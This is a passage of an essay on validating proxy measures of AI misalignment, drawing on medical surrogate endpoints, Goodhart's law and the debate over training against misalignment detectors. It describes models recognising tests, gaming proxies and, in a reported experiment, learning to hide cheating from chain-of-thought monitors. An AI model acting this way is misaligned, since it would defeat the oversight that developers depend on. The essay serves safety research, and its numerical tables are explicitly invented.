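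### Check the measure across mitigations

The most important test is whether mitigations that improve the proxy more also improve the held-out outcome more. The table shows invented results for five mitigations, as percentage-point falls in the rate of bad behaviour. Mitigation E is the only one in which the developer trained the model on the proxy itself.

| Mitigation | Fall on the proxy | Fall on the held-out outcome |
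|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 11 |
| C | 30 | 17 |
| D | 40 | 22 |
| E | 50 | 2 |

For the first four, the best-fitting line is

fall on held-out outcome = 0.5 + 0.54 × fall on proxy

and R² is about 0.999. Even with only four points, the usual approximation puts the lower 95% confidence limit at about 0.93, which would satisfy the trial-level part of the myeloma group's standard for full validation. The line predicts that a mitigation with a 50-point fall on the proxy will reduce the held-out behaviour by 27.5 points, with a 95% prediction interval of about 25 to 30.

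Mitigation E reduces it by only 2 points. With E included, R² is about 0.003. A developer who chose the mitigation with the best score would have picked E and missed the 22-point improvement from D.

As with a drug that has a new mechanism, the scatter of the earlier results did not predict this. Calling E an outlier and reporting an R² of 0.999 is reasonable only if the developer had decided beforehand to use the proxy solely for mitigations that did not train on it.

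Combining different kinds of mitigation can also make a useless measure look good. Schultzberg constructed two classes of product change. Within each class, effects on the score were unrelated to effects on users, but the classes differed in their average effects, so the combined data formed two clusters and gave an R² of 0.81. A release rule that should have kept harmful changes to 5% of releases let through 10.6% when applied to the weaker class. Researchers therefore have to define the class of mitigations before they fit the line.

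Real results will be much noisier than the invented ones. If the errors in the two sets of effects are unrelated,

observed R² = true R² × reliability of effects on the proxy × reliability of effects on the outcome

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that is not error. In one of Schultzberg's examples the true R² is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the observed value is only 0.24. Researchers can estimate the error from the size of each experiment and correct for it. They should measure the proxy and the outcome on separate tasks, because shared errors can inflate R², as they can when statisticians divide a drug trial into small centres.

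The method also needs far more than five mitigations. Schultzberg simulated a company that used past changes to set a release rule, with a true R² of 0.6 and a limit of 5% on harmful releases. The rule exceeded its limit in 20% of the simulations with 100 past changes, and in 6% with 400. Chen and colleagues' agents produced mitigations on this scale, but the researchers audited only a few. If they audited a random sample for each behaviour, including mitigations that scored badly, they could estimate how well gains on the benchmarks predict gains in the audit.

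The benchmarks might predict very little. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The surrogate threshold effect, here the increase in rating needed for a 90% chance that a new headline would attract more clicks than the old one, was 134 points, more than the 100-point scale allowed.

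### Look for ways to improve the score alone

A mitigation can change the score without changing how the model behaves in real use. Researchers can test for several ways this might happen.

If a model may be recognising the test, researchers can suppress its evaluation awareness in both the original model and the copy that received the mitigation, then compare how the two behave. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The mitigation's effect under suppression is usually a better guide to its effect in real use than the ordinary test result. Suppression may also change behaviour in other ways, so researchers need a comparison in which they change unrelated internal activity by the same amount.

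An AI judge may be worse at detecting a model's bad behaviour after the model has been trained to reduce it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of tasks both before and after training. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless responses each time, but training changes the model's wording so that the judge catches 70% of the bad responses instead of 90%. The measured rate falls from 30.5% to 24.5%, although the model misbehaves just as often. Running more tasks would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this error. To detect the problem, people have to label a random sample of responses from before training and another from after, and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

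Researchers can also add cues from the training data to the test questions, as Dubiński and colleagues did, to find misbehaviour that doesn't appear with the standard wording. They should check that the treated model still completes ordinary work.

### State what the validation covers

A surrogate that works for one disease may fail for another. IFP, a US think tank, notes that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. Regulators approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on its effect on progression-free survival, then withdrew the approval when later trials found no effect on survival. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that even within the same disease, a surrogate may perform differently in patients with different characteristics.

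For a measure of misalignment, the statement should name the kinds of mitigation, the models, the tasks and the range of effects in the validation data. In the invented example, it might say that, for four methods that did not train on the proxy, tested in one family of models, falls of 10 to 40 points on the proxy predicted falls about half as large in unauthorised actions on long coding tasks. Readers would then know that the statement did not cover mitigation E.

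A validation done on one generation of models would not cover the next. Before relying on the line fitted to earlier models, a developer could apply a few of the same mitigations to the new model and check whether the results still fall near that line. This would take much less work than a full validation and could reveal that the relationship between the proxy and misalignment had changed.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

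The AI systems that matter most may not exist yet, so developers want to know whether a method will work on models much more capable than today's. Cardiologists can assume that next year's patients will have much the same hearts as this year's. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, compares the developers' problem to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice. It adds that a model might behave well while people can still correct it and differently once it could stop them, which nobody can safely test under realistic conditions.

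Unlike a heart in a drug trial, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Karnofsky points out that if training makes deception rarer in tests, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would be caught. A randomised comparison shows that training caused the fall in measured deception, but not which of these explanations is correct.

Drug companies choose candidate drugs by their effects on surrogates, but they cannot adjust a molecule thousands of times in response to patients' readings. AI developers can adjust a model that many times in response to its proxy score, which is how mitigation E could greatly improve the score while barely improving the outcome.

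Karnofsky lists medicine among the fields where early tests predict later results reasonably well. That is somewhat generous, given how little warning there was before CAST. Doctors also have to treat future patients with drugs whose long-term effects they don't know. But they can at least follow those patients, and they don't have to worry, as AI developers do, that what they are testing will learn to pass the test.

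In other ways, AI researchers are better placed than medical researchers. They can run the same task with and without a mitigation, so they do not need the strong assumptions of principal stratification. They can find the tasks on which the judge's rating improved and check the system's records to see whether the agent's actions improved on those tasks too.

Repeating an experiment is also cheap and usually harms nobody, although the Hugging Face incident showed that tests of capable agents can cause damage outside the company.

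Researchers can also train a model to have a particular fault and test whether the measure detects it. Because they know what the fault is, they can then apply a mitigation and check whether it removed the fault or only stopped the fault from affecting the score. Karnofsky supports building such models, including ones deliberately trained to deceive. The main weakness is that a planted fault may be cruder and easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training.

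*Testbed evals* recommends using many different test cases that share the one feature researchers care about. For example, to study whether a model will be honest about questions too hard for people to check, researchers might train it to be honest on questions a ten-year-old can answer and test it on questions that require a PhD. They should also test whether honesty carries over between subjects and personas, since a change in difficulty may not be special compared with other changes.

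### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

| Variety | What goes wrong | Example |
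|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error in the measure | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The relationship is different at extreme values | A mitigation with a far larger effect than any in the validation data |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal | Suppressing premature heartbeats |
| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |

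*Embedded Agency* considers the regressional kind the easiest to deal with, because researchers can estimate the error and expect a smaller gain than the score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows when this is enough, using a simple model:

measure = goal + error

If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a score 4 points above average implies an average gain of only 2 points on the goal. Higher scores still go with better results on average. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest scores come mainly from error, and among them a higher score can go with a worse result.

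Mitigation E has an error of this kind. Small ordinary scatter in the validation data is therefore not very reassuring if some mitigations could cause a huge error, and training directly on the measure is an obvious way to cause one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect in the kind of training that produces chatbots. In this training, a model is rewarded for answers that score well with a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could compare the proxy with a known standard. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold standard was itself a stand-in for human judgement.

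Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately games the proxy, because their models were too weak to do so. They advised caution in applying the results to more capable models.

### When optimising a proxy must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimising an incomplete measure is certain to end badly. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but resources are too limited to maximise them all at once. An AI system maximises a proxy that includes only some of these features. If the system settles at an optimum, every feature left out of the proxy must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

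"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the others at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, this proxy rises throughout. The total can rise at first, to 20 when all four values are 5, but it falls to 14.1 by the time revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero.

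In this example the lowest possible value is zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a stronger result for cases where a neglected feature can fall far enough. If a condition called compactness also holds, optimisation eventually pushes the total below any chosen level. Compactness means that, for any given level, the states that are at least that good and that resources allow form a closed and bounded set.

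Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because features often cannot fall far enough for the theorem to apply. In one of Neth's examples, people value two features equally, and a system that maximises only one ends with a total of about 4.25, which is worse than a starting total of 6 but better than a starting total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and optimising a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

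Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state always keeps at least one neglected feature above its minimum, so optimising the proxy never reaches that state. Under Actual Balance, some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and reducing it to the minimum would make things worse overall, whatever else improved. Optimising the proxy is then eventually worse than doing nothing.

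Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a developer. The developer can ask whether a model with a perfect test score would still be worse than today's model if everything the test ignores became as bad as possible. It often would be. For example, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of harmful compliance but be useless.

These results are limited as arguments about training because they describe what happens eventually, and Neth accepts that optimising a proxy may do good for some time first. They also assume that improving the measured features eventually uses up resources that the unmeasured ones need. This is plausible for a model's effort or willingness to help, but less so for honesty. Making a model more honest on tested topics need not make it less honest on others, and may make it more honest there too.

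Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the system's effects change, so that it always includes the features that currently matter most and least. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The more practical advice is to stop optimizing the proxy when the true outcome starts to get worse, though this still requires a way to detect the decline, such as a held-out outcome.

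### Which measures to train on

A developer with several detectors of misalignment has to decide which to use in training and which to keep for checking the result. Researchers have debated this on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI safety.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) compares these two uses of a detector to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Validating is like stopping strangers and asking them to translate a phrase, where the first who can do it probably speaks French. Training is like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for the translation, because passers-by who don't speak French will look it up.

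MacDermott also gives an example in which 10% of the models from a set of training methods are aligned, and a detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the models to pass, and misaligned models easily learn to do so, the chance remains 10%. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding the failures raises the chance only to about 2%.

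A reply on the Alignment Forum argued that training on a detector can still be the better choice, because it may also increase the share of aligned models. In MacDermott's example, if training on the detector raised that share from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by using it only to discard failures, even if every model then passed. If training raised the share only to 30%, discarding failures would be better. But only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

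The calculation also treats each model as an independent attempt. One team's models share many flaws, so repeated failures suggest that the team's methods rarely work. If the team revises its methods in response to each result, it is optimising its models to pass the detector, even if it doesn't use the detector in training.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a LessWrong post, favours training on some detectors. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The post notes that standard safety training already relies on proxies, such as whether a person or an AI judge likes an answer. It suggests that with enough strong and varied detectors, behaving well may be easier for a model than fooling them all. It also recommends working out which principle a model has broken and teaching that principle, since merely penalising each detected offence may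 teach the model to hide its offences.

Critics replied that developers must keep at least one good measure, and anything similar to it, out of training. Otherwise developers cannot tell whether bad behaviour has stopped or is only hidden. Some critics would keep the chain of thought as that measure. An OpenAI experiment supports their concern. When researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* takes an intermediate view, that training against a detector is more useful the harder the detector is to fool.

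Both sides want to keep some measures out of training. They disagree mainly about how different those measures must be from the ones a developer trains on, and experiments can address that question. One participant proposed training a model against one of several methods of detecting misalignment, then measuring how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

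If misbehaviour falls and the other methods still catch what is left, they can serve as held-out measures. If they also get worse at catching it, they share the first detector's weaknesses, and their agreement with it is poor evidence that the mitigation worked. Models with planted faults would suit this experiment well because it requires a reliable count of the remaining misbehaviour. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment for different kinds of detector, because success with one pair is weak evidence of success with another.

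### Proxies as a research discipline

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, also defends the use of proxies. Since nobody can yet study future systems directly, the team advises researchers to state their safety goal, choose a task on today's models that should measure progress towards it, and judge their methods by the results. This discourages work that is intellectually satisfying but has no practical use. The team also recommends regularly looking for faults in the proxy and replacing it when it no longer tracks the goal.

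A reviewer of the proposal objected that it does not explain how researchers would know when that had happened. Schultzberg identifies the same problem in companies. Once a company releases or rejects changes based on a score alone, it stops collecting outcome data on those changes, so the score could stop predicting the outcome without anyone noticing. The remedy is to measure the outcome for a random sample of those changes anyway. A developer could likewise give a random share of its mitigations the full held-out assessment, whatever their proxy scores, and check whether the results still fit the line.
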